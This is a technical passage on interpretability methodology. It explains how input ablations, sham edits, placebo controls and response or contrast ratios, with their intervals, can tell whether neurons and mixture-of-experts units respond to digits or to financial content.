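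Discarding failed edits can bias the sample. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) drops texts that the editor hardly changed, texts that it cut short, and texts that lack the structure an edit requires. If an edit removes digits, the texts with the most digits will probably fail most often, leaving mainly narrative passages. Researchers should decide which texts to discard without looking at the unit's responses, and should report how many they discarded and of what kind.

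### Which tokens to read

The researcher must also choose the tokens at which to record the unit's response, and should do so in advance. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) records each neuron at a single declared position, the first token of the item under study, because a neuron's usual activity depends on the position in the text.

In "Revenue from 340 stores rose last year", the words "Revenue from" come before the number. In a model that reads only from left to right, later text cannot affect the unit's response to these words, so that response should be the same in all five versions of the sentence, apart from rounding. Any larger difference means the recording contains an error, and checking for one requires no extra data.

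The response at the position of "340" shows whether the unit reacts to the digits directly. But the comparison is least fair at this position, because the edit puts a completely different token there. Even a unit that has nothing to do with digits may respond differently to "340" and "the".

The words "stores rose last year" are the same in every version, so a change there can only come from the context (or from a shift in position, if the edit changed the number of tokens). They are also the better place to test a claim about subject matter, because a unit that responds to company finances should be active on at least some of these words, with or without the number. If it is active at 340 and nowhere else, the label "financial text" is doubtful even before any edit.

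Measuring activation only at the unedited words would miss a neuron that simply responds to digits, since its activation there is low in both versions. The researcher should therefore report activation at the edited and unedited words separately. An average over the whole sentence mixes the two and also changes with the number of tokens, which is a particular problem for experts.

### Why removal is not enough

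If the edit passes every check and the unit's response collapses when the digits are removed, the digits were necessary for the response in these texts. Digits alone may not be enough to produce it, because the unit might be active only at digits in financial texts.

To distinguish these cases, the researcher has to put digits into unrelated content. That leads to a design with four conditions, which combines two subjects with the presence or absence of digits:

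| Text | If the unit follows digits | If it follows finance | If it needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from 340 stores rose last year | high | high | high | high |
| Revenue from the stores rose last year | low | high | low | high |
| Birdsong from 340 trees faded at dusk | high | low | low | high |
| Birdsong from the trees faded at dusk | low | low | low | low |

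An experiment that only removes digits from financial texts covers just the first two rows, where a unit that responds to digits on any subject looks the same as one that responds only to digits in financial texts. The sentence about 340 trees distinguishes the two by testing whether digits are sufficient without the financial subject.

The sentence about birdsong without a number provides the baseline. It also makes it possible to measure how far the effect of the digits depends on the subject. Let F be the unit's mean response to financial texts and U its mean response to unrelated texts, each with or without digits:

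interaction = (F with digits − F without) − (U with digits − U without)

This difference is zero for a unit that responds only to digits and for a unit that responds only to finance. It is positive if the unit responds only when both are present, and negative if either is enough. It can also be negative because a selection rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the router already selects an expert on nearly every token of a financial text, adding digits can hardly raise the rate.

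*What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, 2026) uses a similar design to show that testing one change at a time can miss a combined effect, though it studies a model's answers rather than its units. Du took questions that Qwen3-4B had answered wrongly from a set of retrieved passages, and either added a missing passage, deleted irrelevant ones, or did both. Both changes were possible for 600 of these questions. For 89 of those, the answer became correct only when both changes were made, so testing each change separately would have suggested that neither mattered.

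Bus timetables are not an ideal choice of unrelated text, because they differ from annual reports in layout and sentence structure as well as in subject. The invented sentences above avoid some of these differences by using the same number in the same position. A researcher should still include several kinds of unrelated text, such as recipes and sports results. If a unit responds to digits in recipes but not in timetables, it does not follow digits in general, and testing it on either subject alone would be misleading.

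### Sham edits

Models react to almost any change in a text. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. It changed its answer almost as often, in 14.1 per cent of cases, when the researchers only paraphrased one sentence, so the first result is weak evidence of sensitivity to gender.

A sham edit, which serves the same purpose as that paraphrase, changes as much of the text as the ablation does but leaves the digits in place. If the ablation replaces "340" with "the", a suitable sham also replaces one token, giving "Revenue from 340 shops rose last year". The evidence that the unit responds to digits is how much more the ablation lowers its response than the sham does.

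For single units, this comparison with a paraphrase is almost essential. A unit's activation on a given text is the same every time, apart from rounding, so even a tiny change after an edit will look real if it is compared only with random variation in the model. Yang and colleagues found that random variation was too weak a standard even for answers, which do vary from run to run. Of 24 effects they tested, 14 exceeded random variation, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

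The size of the sham edit matters. When the researchers paraphrased 5 per cent of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice on whether the patient could manage at home in 6 per cent of cases. When they paraphrased 60 per cent, it changed its advice in 14 per cent. They therefore aimed to make each paraphrase change the same share of tokens as the edit under study, to within half a percentage point. They then repeated an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on such advice. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five involved the smaller of two models and one change of style, the addition of expressive words such as "really".

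Length and position need matching too. In Du's experiments, adding missing passages lengthened the prompt by about 57 tokens on average, while deleting irrelevant ones shortened it by about 451. The shams put unrelated passages of the same length in the same places, which brought the average difference in length below 0.2 tokens. Compared with these shams, adding the right passages corrected an extra 22 per cent of the wrong answers and deleting irrelevant ones corrected an extra 10 per cent, so length alone does not explain the effects.

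A sham edit can fail by changing the meaning. If it replaces "revenue" with "money", a unit that responds to company finances may respond less, and the sham will then seem to have as large an effect as removing the digits. Yang and colleagues point out that such errors make their test more cautious, because the effect under study has to exceed a larger baseline. Finding no difference from the sham is therefore weaker evidence of no effect than it seems. The sham-edited texts should get the same blind checks as the ablated ones.

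Researchers can also test the procedure on cases where the answer is obvious. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 87 per cent of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase. Raising the patient's age by one year changed the answer to that question hardly more often than a paraphrase did. An equivalent test for a digit ablation would use the same texts to record a neuron already known to be active at every digit. If the neuron still responds after the edit, something is wrong with the edit or the recording.

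### A placebo with the same label

When researchers cannot edit the texts, they can sometimes still estimate how much surface form contributes. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) did this for mixture-of-experts models that judged whether a step in a worked solution was correct. While a model read one solution, they replaced its internal state at the last token of the step with a state recorded from the solution to another problem. In eight of nine models, a state taken from an erroneous step pushed the judgement further towards "incorrect" than a state taken from a correct step.

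The erroneous and correct steps also differed in their words, so the models might have been reacting to wording. To estimate this effect, the researchers ran what they call a placebo, comparing states from two steps with the same label, both correct or both erroneous. They used a simple classifier based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) to pick the step that looked more like an error. If the models were reacting only to wording, that step should push the judgement towards "incorrect" even though the label had not changed.

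The data needed for the comparison were available for eight models and 195 of the 290 pairs of solutions. The effects in the table are differences in how strongly the model prefers "incorrect" to "correct", measured in log probability per token.

| Model | Effect of a different label | Placebo: same label, different wording | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.183 | −0.004 | yes |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning | 0.140 | 0.016 | yes |
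| Nemotron-3 Nano | 0.075 | 0.004 | yes |
| Gemma 4 | 0.805 | −0.157 | yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.130 | 0.030 | yes |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.213 | 0.019 | yes |
| OLMoE | 0.169 | 0.111 | no |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.008 | −0.013 | no |

To pass, a model's real effect had to be clearly above both zero and the placebo effect, and the placebo effect had to be either indistinguishable from zero or less than a quarter of the real effect. Qwen3.6 failed because it had no clear real effect. OLMoE failed because its placebo effect was about two-thirds of its real effect, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference (−0.009 to 0.124) included zero. Much of OLMoE's apparent response to correctness was therefore associated with wording.

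Du and colleagues conclude only that the internal states of the six models that passed carry something about correctness beyond what this classifier picks up. The test does not isolate correctness itself or rule out surface features that word frequencies miss. The researchers designed the placebo after the main experiment, using existing runs, and the qualifying pairs were not a random sample. When they ordered the steps by word count instead, five models passed. The experiment replaced the whole internal state at one token, so it cannot show whether any single neuron or expert responds to wording.

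The same idea is easy to apply to digits. A researcher can take pairs of financial texts, one with many digits and one with few, and check whether the unit responds more to the one with more digits. Both texts have the same label, so the label cannot explain a difference. But texts with many digits may also be more technical or formal, so this is a useful first check but does not replace editing.

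### When the digits are the content

In some texts, removing the surface feature also removes the content. For example, removing the digits from "347 + 251 =" removes the problem. *Modular Arithmetic* identifies groups of neurons that each handle one digit position in such sums, and intervening on one group mainly changes the corresponding digit of the answer. There is no clear answer to whether these neurons respond to form or to meaning, because the 3 in 347 is both a written character and the number of hundreds.

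A number's digits and its value may be just as hard to separate inside the model. Levy and Geva recovered all of a number's digits from Llama 3's vectors 91 per cent of the time on average, but recovered the value as a whole less than 1 per cent of the time. If a model stores an amount digit by digit, a unit that responds to "amounts" may be using the same information as one that responds to "digits".

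Researchers can then keep the form and change its role. The characters 911 are a quantity in "911 people attended" and a telephone number in "she dialled 911". A unit that responds equally to both is probably responding to the characters. For ordinary words, Ait Hou and Hwa test one word in two senses. They also test pairs of synonyms, which change the form and keep the meaning, and pairs of unrelated words, which change both.

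Programming code needs the same approach, since deleting a keyword or a bracket usually breaks the program. To find neurons that respond to Python's "for" loops, Wilam compares "for" at the start of a loop with "for" in a comment, in a quoted string or as part of a name, so that only the token's function differs. Changing form while keeping meaning is also easier in code than in prose, because a programmer can rename every variable without affecting what the program does. Digits can rarely be replaced in this way, because changing the 0 in "total = 0" to a word produces an error or a different program.

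Some financial texts keep their content when the figures are removed, but others do not. An editor can take the figures out of a paragraph about rising revenue and leave a sensible paragraph, while the same edit reduces a balance sheet to a column of headings. A unit that still responds to the edited paragraph may depend on digits in the balance sheet. Removing the figures cannot test this, because it also changes the balance sheet's content.

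## What does the size of the response ratio show?

A neuron has a mean activation of 4.0 on a set of financial texts and 0.9 on the same texts without their digits. Its response ratio is 0.9 / 4.0 = 0.23, so removing the digits eliminated more than three-quarters of its response. It may well be a digit neuron, but a neuron that responds only to digits in financial text could have the same ratio.

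### Two ratios with one name

The response ratio compares two versions of the same texts:

response ratio = mean response after the input ablation / mean response before it

The contrast ratio compares two different sets of texts:

contrast ratio = mean response to target texts / mean response to comparison texts

Researchers call both contrast ratios and response ratios "ratios", and the names they use don't always show which kind is meant. *CRISP* (2025), which describes a method for making a model forget a concept, selects learned features by their "relative activation ratio". This is a contrast ratio, because it divides a feature's total activation on texts about the concept by its total activation on texts that the model should still handle well. The "effect retention" in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, is a response ratio, because it divides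 a feature's contribution on a paraphrase by its contribution on the original text.

A response ratio of 1 means that the edit did not change the unit's mean response, whereas a contrast ratio of 1 means that the unit does not distinguish the two sets of texts.

### Subtracting the baseline

Many units are somewhat active on all texts, and the response ratio counts this activity as part of what survived. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 4.0 on financial texts with digits, 2.0 on the same texts without digits, and 2.0 on unrelated texts without digits. Its response ratio is 0.5, although without digits it responds no more to financial texts than to any others. Subtracting the baseline fixes this:

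corrected ratio = (content only − neither) / (content with digits − neither)

"Neither" is the mean response to unrelated texts without digits. For this neuron, the corrected ratio is 0.

*Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide to the statistics of ratios, describes an old example of the same mistake. The amount of blood the heart pumps per beat rises in a straight line with body weight, but the line does not pass through zero. Doctors who used the average ratio of the two as their standard automatically placed light people above it and heavy people below it. In the same way, a unit with a high baseline will seem to keep more of its response than a unit with a low one.

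Correcting the response ratio for a baseline can lower it substantially. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, when a rare learned feature was active on a text, it was also active on a paraphrase of that text in 69.0 per cent of cases and on a paraphrase of a different text in 45.2 per cent. If we treat the second figure as the baseline, the corrected ratio is (0.690 − 0.452) / (1 − 0.452) = 0.43. The paper's improved method raised the first figure to 75.5 per cent and the second to 50.7 per cent, so the gap between them hardly changed.

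### Four units with the same contrast ratio

The table gives invented mean responses for four units in the four conditions that combine financial content with digits. The contrast ratio compares the first condition with the last.

| Unit | Content with digits | Content only | Digits only | Neither | Contrast ratio | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.80 |
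| Q | 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.23 |
| R | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.15 |
| S | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.98 |

A search for "financial" units would rank all four equally. The response ratio is high for P and S and low for Q and R, but the two units in each pair behave very differently.

Q is a digit detector, since it responds almost as strongly to digits in unrelated texts as to digits in financial ones. R responds strongly only when financial content and digits occur together. Digits in unrelated texts raise its response only from 0.4 to 0.7, so R is not a purer digit detector than Q, even though its response ratio is lower.

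P mostly follows the content. S responds to either financial content or digits, so a bus timetable activates it almost as much as an annual report. Removing the digits has little effect on S because the financial content remains. Its higher response ratio therefore doesn't show that it responds more to meaning than P does.

The corrected ratio does not solve this problem, because it also leaves out the digits-only condition. To use all four conditions, we can split the full response above the baseline into three parts: what content adds alone, what digits add alone, and the interaction, which is the extra effect of having both. The table shows each part as a share of the total, so each row sums to 1, apart from rounding.

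| Unit | Content alone (the corrected ratio) | Digits alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Q | 0.14 | 0.92 | −0.06 |
| R | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| S | 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.92 |

Researchers who intervene on components inside a model face the same difficulty. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, corrupting either one changes the output, but repairing only one in a corrupted run has no effect. If either one is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, but repairing either in a corrupted run restores the output.

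In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these two cases AND and OR gates, and add an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately. They show that corruption can miss some inputs of OR gates and repair can miss some inputs of AND gates, but each method finds all the inputs of the other two gate types, so they combine the two methods.

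R behaves like an AND gate and S like an OR gate. Removing the digits from a financial text leaves S at 3.9, and removing the financial content leaves it at 3.8. A researcher who removed only one feature at a time could conclude that S responds to neither.

*Beyond Token Scale* reports both kinds of test on learned features that detect reasoning. One test removes the surface cues of the reasoning but keeps its structure, and the other does the reverse. Features trained on whole passages still detected the reasoning without its cues and did not detect it in texts that had only the cues. Of the four units above, only P behaves like this.

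### Low, high and intermediate ratios

A ratio near 0 means that the response depended on something the edit removed. That could be the digits themselves or something else, such as ordinary grammar if the edit left broken sentences.

A ratio near 1 means the unit's response did not depend on the digits in these texts. The unit might respond to the subject or to a surface feature that the edit left in place. A neuron with an activation of 4.0 on every token of every text also has a response ratio of 1. Its contrast ratio is 1, and its corrected ratio is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

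Intermediate ratios are the hardest to interpret. A unit with mean responses of 4.0, 2.2, 2.2 and 0.4 in the four conditions has a corrected ratio of 0.5, because content and digits each contribute half. A unit that keeps its whole response in half of the texts and loses it in the other half could also have a ratio of 0.5. Such a unit might respond to the subject in written paragraphs and to digits in tables. A plot of the change in response for each text would distinguish the two cases.

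*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a mean can describe individual cases badly, though it measured the effect of removing experts rather than digits. It switched off up to seven of the experts running on a token in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and recorded how much the model's prediction error rose at 500 token positions. With seven experts off in layer 15, the mean rise was 0.431 nats (a nat is a unit of log probability), but the median was below 0.02 nats, and at 5 per cent of positions the rise was about 2.6 nats or more.

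A ratio above 1 means the response increased. The digits may have been suppressing the unit, or the unit may respond to the words that replaced them. The increase can also be an effect of averaging. Suppose "Revenue from 340 stores rose last year" is split into nine tokens, one for each word and digit. If a neuron has an activation of 0 at each digit and 2.0 at each word, its mean is 1.33. Deleting the number raises the mean to 2.0, a response ratio of 1.5, although the activation at each word is unchanged. An expert's ratio can also exceed 1 because the edit lowered other experts' scores in top-k selection.

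### Why there is no universal cut-off

The ratio depends on where the researcher measures the response, so a rule such as "below 0.5 means surface selectivity" can mislead. Suppose the sentence about 340 stores is now split into seven tokens, with "340" as a single token. A neuron has an activation of 4.0 at "340" and 0.4 at each of the other six tokens. The researcher replaces "340" with "the", where the activation is also 0.4.

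| Tokens included | Before | After | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited position | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| The unedited words | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| The whole sentence | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

All three ratios describe the same neuron and the same edit.

The ratio also depends on the kind of edit, so the researcher should compare it with the ratios from sham edits. A ratio of 0.7 after removing the digits is clearly lower if the unit's sham ratios mostly lie between 0.9 and 1.1, but not if they range from 0.5 to 1.4.

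*Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) checks its cut-off against untouched words. The researchers removed the sound of single words from recordings and scored how strongly this affected each word in a speech model's output. They chose a cut-off score of 2 in advance. Of the words whose sound they had removed, 69.8 per cent scored above it, compared with 1.33 per cent of untouched words at least two positions away. The share of untouched words above the cut-off was at most 3.2 per cent for every combination of model and speech collection.

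Reporting only whether each word scored above or below a cut-off hides gradual change, even when the cut-off is well chosen. When the study divided the words into five equal groups by score, the share that the models still produced without the sound fell steadily, from 76–83 per cent in the lowest group to 1 per cent in the highest.

### Small and negative denominators

Activations can be negative in many recent models, which makes some response ratios meaningless. If a neuron's mean activation falls from −1 to −2, the ratio is 2, the same as for a rise from 1 to 2. If the mean falls from 0.05 to −0.10, the ratio is −2, although both values may be close to zero compared with the neuron's usual activations.

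The corrected ratio is also unreliable when the unit responds almost equally to financial texts with digits and unrelated texts without them. Its denominator is then close to zero, so a small error in either mean can change the ratio greatly. Researchers should calculate it only for units whose responses clearly differ between those two conditions on new texts.

A common way to avoid division by zero is to add a small constant ε to the denominator, as *CRISP* does. But when a feature is almost inactive on the comparison texts, the ratio then depends mainly on the choice of ε. If a feature's total activation is 5 on the target texts and 0 on the comparison texts, the ratio is 500 with ε = 0.01 and 5 million with ε = 0.000001. *CRISP* also requires that a feature be active on many more tokens in the target texts than in the comparison texts, which limits the influence of features that are almost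 always inactive.

Another option is to set a minimum denominator. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, divides the similarity between a language model and recorded brain activity by the reliability of the brain recordings. Jia treats a reliability that is negative, missing or below 0.10 as invalid and reports no ratio for it. The value 0.10 suits that scale and would be arbitrary for neurons, but it is good practice to fix some minimum before seeing the results.

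Some measures do not divide by a mean response. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) takes the absolute value of each activation, subtracts a neuron's mean on distractor prompts from its mean on target prompts, and divides by its standard deviation over all prompts. Activations of −2 and 2 both count as 2, so a digit ablation that turned one into the other would leave this measure unchanged.

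*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses only the order of the responses. It sorts sentences by a neuron's value, from highest to lowest, and calculates the average precision. At each target sentence, this measure takes the share of sentences up to and including that one that are targets, then averages these shares. With three target sentences in places 1, 2 and 4, the result is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.92. The measure works with negative values, but it does not reflect the size of the response. If removing the digits halved the response to every financial sentence but those sentences all stayed at the top of the list, the average precision would still be 1.

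### Averaging over texts

A researcher can summarise the response ratio over several texts by dividing the mean response after the edit by the mean response before it, or by calculating a ratio for each text and averaging the ratios. The two methods can give widely different results.

For example, a unit's response might fall from 4.0 to 0.8 on three texts and rise from 0.1 to 0.4 on a fourth. The ratio of the mean responses is 0.23, but the mean of the four ratios (0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 4.0) is 1.15. The first result suggests that the unit has lost most of its response, while the second suggests a slight increase. The difference comes entirely from the fourth text, on which the unit was almost inactive.

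Franz advises against averaging individual ratios unless the denominators stay well away from zero and the numerators vary more where the denominators are larger. In his simulations with normally distributed data, the average of the ratios was biased and varied more than the ratio of the means. Under some conditions, its confidence interval was accurate with 20 pairs of measurements but missed the true ratio too often with 500, because it had narrowed around a biased value. Discarding the most extreme ratios reduced the variability but not the bias.

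von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, point out that for normally distributed measurements the average of the single ratios has no true value to estimate. Denominators close to zero occur just often enough to prevent it from settling as the sample grows.

Averaging the logarithms of the ratios treats proportional increases and decreases equally. Ratios of 0.5 in one text and 2 in another average to 1.25, although one response halved and the other doubled. Their logarithms are −0.69 and 0.69, which average to zero, and converting back gives a ratio of 1. For the four texts above, this method gives 0.42, so it reduces the influence of the unusual text but does not remove it. It suits responses whose errors grow in proportion to their size, but it requires every response to be positive. Many neurons have an activation of exactly zero after an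 edit, and zero has no logarithm. Adding a small constant to avoid zeros brings back the difficulty with ε.

For a digit ablation, the ratio of the means is usually the better summary, accompanied by a plot or table of the changes in individual texts.

### How uncertain is the ratio?

A different sample of texts would give a different ratio, so each ratio needs an interval. A simple way to get one is the bootstrap, which *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) describes for comparing the speed of two computer systems. For a digit ablation with 50 pairs of texts, the researcher draws 50 pairs at random with replacement, keeping each original with its edited version, and calculates the ratio of the means. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the ratios form the interval. For the corrected ratio, the researcher also redraws the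 unrelated texts.

If several passages come from the same annual report, resampling should redraw whole reports rather than single passages. Jia treats participants the same way, averaging each participant's runs before redrawing participants. Jia reports no interval when there is only one participant, and ten passages from one report would not justify an interval either.

The ordinary bootstrap fails when the denominator could be zero. Franz considers it safe if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its mean, and notes that with fewer than 15 pairs the interval tends to be slightly too narrow. Otherwise, he recommends a method that the statistician Edgar Fieller developed. For each possible ratio r, it calculates

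T = (mean after − r · mean before) / standard error of that difference

The interval contains every r for which T is not significantly different from zero.

Suppose the mean response of a neuron is 4.0 before the edit, with a standard error of 0.3, and 0.9 after it, with a standard error of 0.2. If the errors are independent and there are 50 texts, Fieller's interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.34. Now suppose the mean before the edit is only 0.4, with the same standard error. The interval then has no upper or lower limit. Von Luxburg and Franz explain that the denominator could be arbitrarily close to zero, on either side of it, so the ratio could be almost anything. A method that always gives finite limits will look better but can be badly wrong. In one example that Franz recalculated, the denominator was barely significantly different from zero. Fieller's upper limit was 498, while those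 from the other methods were below 10.

### When no drop is visible

If the response ratio is 0.9, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.25, the drop is not significant, because the interval includes 1. But the interval also includes 0.6, which would mean that 40 per cent of the response had disappeared. A researcher might report only that the unit's response "survives the removal of digits", which would leave out that possibility.

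To support a claim of survival, the researcher has to decide in advance what range of ratios counts as a negligible change, then show that the whole interval lies within it. If the range is 0.9 to 1.1, an interval from 0.94 to 1.05 supports the claim. An interval from 0.55 to 1.25 supports neither survival nor loss, so the researcher needs to test more texts.

A measure can also be too close to its maximum to register a change. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed one expert that the router had selected for texts about a concept, and compared the effect with that of removing another expert. On 64 prompts per concept, it found no reliable extra drop in the probability of words that belong to the concept. But for prompts about time, the model had given these words a probability of 99.98 per cent before any expert was removed. Halving the odds in their favour would have lowered that only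 to 99.96 per cent. The paper suggests that the model may be compensating for the missing expert, which is another reason not to conclude from the lack of an extra drop that the expert plays no part.

A change can be hidden in the same way when a neuron's activation flattens out at high values, or when the router already selects an expert on nearly every token. In these cases, it helps to measure an earlier quantity that has no maximum, such as the gate logit.

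### A response in units of ordinary variation

A difference between two means avoids small and negative denominators, but a difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron that normally varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens. Wilam therefore expresses the difference in units of each neuron's normal variation and calls the result a calibrated concept profile. The study measured all 147,456 feed-forward neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for code, on Python constructs such as the "for" loop.

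A program generated three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains the construct in its role, such as "for" at the start of a loop.
- Set B contains the same token outside that role, for instance in a comment.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct.

The program drew everything else (names, nesting, length, nearby constructs) at the rates Wilam had measured in 253,398 public Python files, and logged every draw. It built the prompts for each construct from eight basic shapes, with 90 different surroundings per shape, making 720 prompts per set.

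Set C provides the scale. For each neuron, it gives an ordinary mean μ0 and an ordinary standard deviation σ0, and each activation x becomes

z = (x − μ0) / σ0

A neuron's ordinary activity depends on where it is measured, so Wilam calculated μ0 and σ0 separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and which fifth of the prompt it is in. A neuron's entry in the profile is its mean z over set A minus its mean z over set B. An entry of 2 means that the neuron's response to the construct is two ordinary standard deviations higher than its response to the token alone.

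The same scale works for a digit ablation. If μ0 is the baseline, the corrected ratio is the mean z after the edit divided by the mean z before it, as long as the kind of position stays the same. However, the profile compares different conditions from the response ratio. For the four invented units, set A is content with digits and set B is digits only. The differences before scaling are 3.2 for P, 0.3 for Q, 3.3 for R and 0.2 for S. These differences group P with R and Q with S, whereas the response ratio groups P with S and Q with R, so the two measures together distinguish all four units.

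To measure the noise, Wilam generated sets A and B twice, with the same basic shapes but new surroundings. Each version gives a profile, which is a list of 147,456 numbers. If cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists, their distance is

d = √(2(1 − cos))

and this distance, the twin unit, becomes the yardstick for comparing any two profiles of that construct. Before interpreting a profile, Wilam runs nine checks. The table gives the results for the model at the end of its main training.

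| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twin agreement | Do the two versions give the same profile? | median cosine 0.986 |
| Convergence | How many prompts are enough? | median 56 of 720 for a cosine of 0.99 |
| Length | Do longer prompts change the profile? | median 2.4% of neurons affected, but 49% for "for" and 55% for "with" |
| Re-weighting | Do other proportions of names, nesting and so on change it? | yes, by a median of 2.34 twin units |
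| Calibration | Are the stated intervals wide enough? | typically, but too narrow for 33 of 188 constructs |
| Companions | Do sets A and B have the same nearby constructs? | no, with differences of 19 to 68 percentage points against a limit of 15 |
| Shuffled labels | Does a profile remain if A and B labels are random? | the real profile is 10.7 times the random one (median) |
| Split halves | Do two halves of one set give a "profile"? | the real profile is 12.8 times as large (median) |
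| Minimum σ0 | Does the lower limit on σ0 matter? | hardly, at a median of 0.004 twin units |

The two checks on random profiles use the 95th percentile of the random results as the comparison, and only these two can stop the analysis. The other checks limit which conclusions are safe, and two of them are serious here. The profile clearly depends on the mixture of prompts, and for compound statements such as loops it includes a response to the surrounding code. When Wilam re-weighted set B to match set A's nearby constructs, the profile of "for" moved by 2.95 twin units and that of "with" by 5.50. Not every entry for "for" can therefore be read as a response to loops.

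The scale affects which neurons seem important. Wilam calls the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest entries a construct's carriers. When the scale was based on fewer kinds of position, the carriers overlapped with the original ones by a median of 73 to 87 per cent, depending on the scale. For many constructs, this was less than the overlap between the two versions of the prompts. The scale also affects comparisons of the same construct over training. Between the first saved version of the model and the end of main training, the size of the profile for "for" fell to 52 per cent of its starting value in raw activations but rose to 105 per cent in standardised ones, because the neurons' ordinary variation had shrunk. Wilam therefore measures size in raw units and uses standardised values to identify the neurons.

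In a copy of the model with random weights, the cosine between the two versions was only about 0.71, and the profiles were about a tenth as large as those of trained models. The profile therefore mostly reflects what the model has learned and depends much less on the prompts and the calculation.

The carriers of "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension (a compact way to build a list), which are the same token in different roles, overlapped by about 25 per cent. The overlap was 49 per cent between an indented "for" and one at the start of a line, which both open a loop but are different tokens for this model. Chance would give 5 per cent, and the carriers found with the two versions of the prompts overlapped by 84 to 87 per cent. Wilam concludes that the carriers follow neither the token nor the role alone. However, the comparison is somewhat biased towards the role, because subtracting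 set B cancels the response of neurons that are active at every "for".

Wilam also set the carriers' activations to zero at places where Python's grammar determines the next token. At the end of main training, this raised the prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing the same number of random neurons did, and it exceeded the random average for 14 of 16 constructs. Each set of carriers contains 7,373 neurons, so the result doesn't confirm the role of any single neuron.

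The results come from one model, one programming language and mostly short prompts. To apply the method to digits in prose, a researcher would need a reference collection of ordinary text, a way to identify the role of each number, and a set B with the same digits in texts on other subjects. Set B may be hard to match to set A, since the two differed in more than the role of the token even in generated code, where a program controlled every prompt.

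## Why do ratios mislead more for experts than for neurons?

A neuron has one activation at each token, but researchers can measure an expert's response in four ways. The same edit to a text can barely affect one of these measures and change another twentyfold.

### Four measures of one expert

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) gives the formula for the gate logit of expert i in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 32 experts in each of its 24 layers:

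s_i = w_i · x + b_i

Here x is the token's vector after rescaling. The gate logit is the same kind of weighted sum that a neuron computes before its nonlinear function. The table compares it with the other three measures.

| Measure | What it records at one token | Value if the expert does not run | Do other experts' logits affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate logit | the router's raw score | still recorded | no |
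| Selection | whether the expert runs | 0 | yes |
| Routing weight | the expert's share of the mixture | 0 | yes |
| Output size | length of the vector the expert adds | 0 | yes, through selection and weight |

An expert's routing weight can fall even if its own logit stays the same. If eight experts share the whole weight and one has a logit 1 higher than the other seven, its weight is 0.28. If the other seven rise to its level, its weight drops to 0.125. In models that keep the original shares, the experts that do not run affect its weight too. ElKady and colleagues point out that the selected experts' shares can sum to well below one when the router's scores are nearly equal, so all the selected experts have small weights at such tokens.

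Output sizes are hard to compare between layers. *From Observation to Intervention* measured how far a layer's output moved when the researchers set one active expert's contribution to zero. In OLMoE, the average distance was 0.0041 in the first layer and 0.1697 in the last, about 41 times as large.

Researchers often label experts by how often the router selects them. For example, *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) takes the experts that the router selects most often for a language in each layer, and calls an expert exclusive to that language if the language dominates its selections.

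Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, combine the selection rate A with a measure of certainty:

score = (1 − H) · A

Here H is the average of −p log p, and p is the expert's routing weight among the selected experts. The formula is meant to give high scores to experts that the router selects with confidence, but −p log p is small when p is close to either 0 or 1, so an expert can get a high score without contributing much. For example, an expert that runs on every token scores 0.92 with a weight of 0.02 but only 0.63 with a weight of 0.4 (using natural logarithms).

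### From a gradual score to an on/off response

Suppose an expert's gate logits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the router selects the expert whenever its logit is above 2. On comparison texts the mean logit is 0, and the expert runs on 2.3 per cent of tokens. On financial texts the mean is 2, and the expert runs on 50 per cent of tokens, 22 times as often. An equal rise in the mean from 2 to 4 would increase the selection rate from 50 to 97.7 per cent, less than a twofold increase.

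| Mean logit, comparison texts | Mean logit, financial texts | Selection rate, comparison | Selection rate, financial | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 118 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 22 |
| 1 | 3 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 97.7% | 1.95 |

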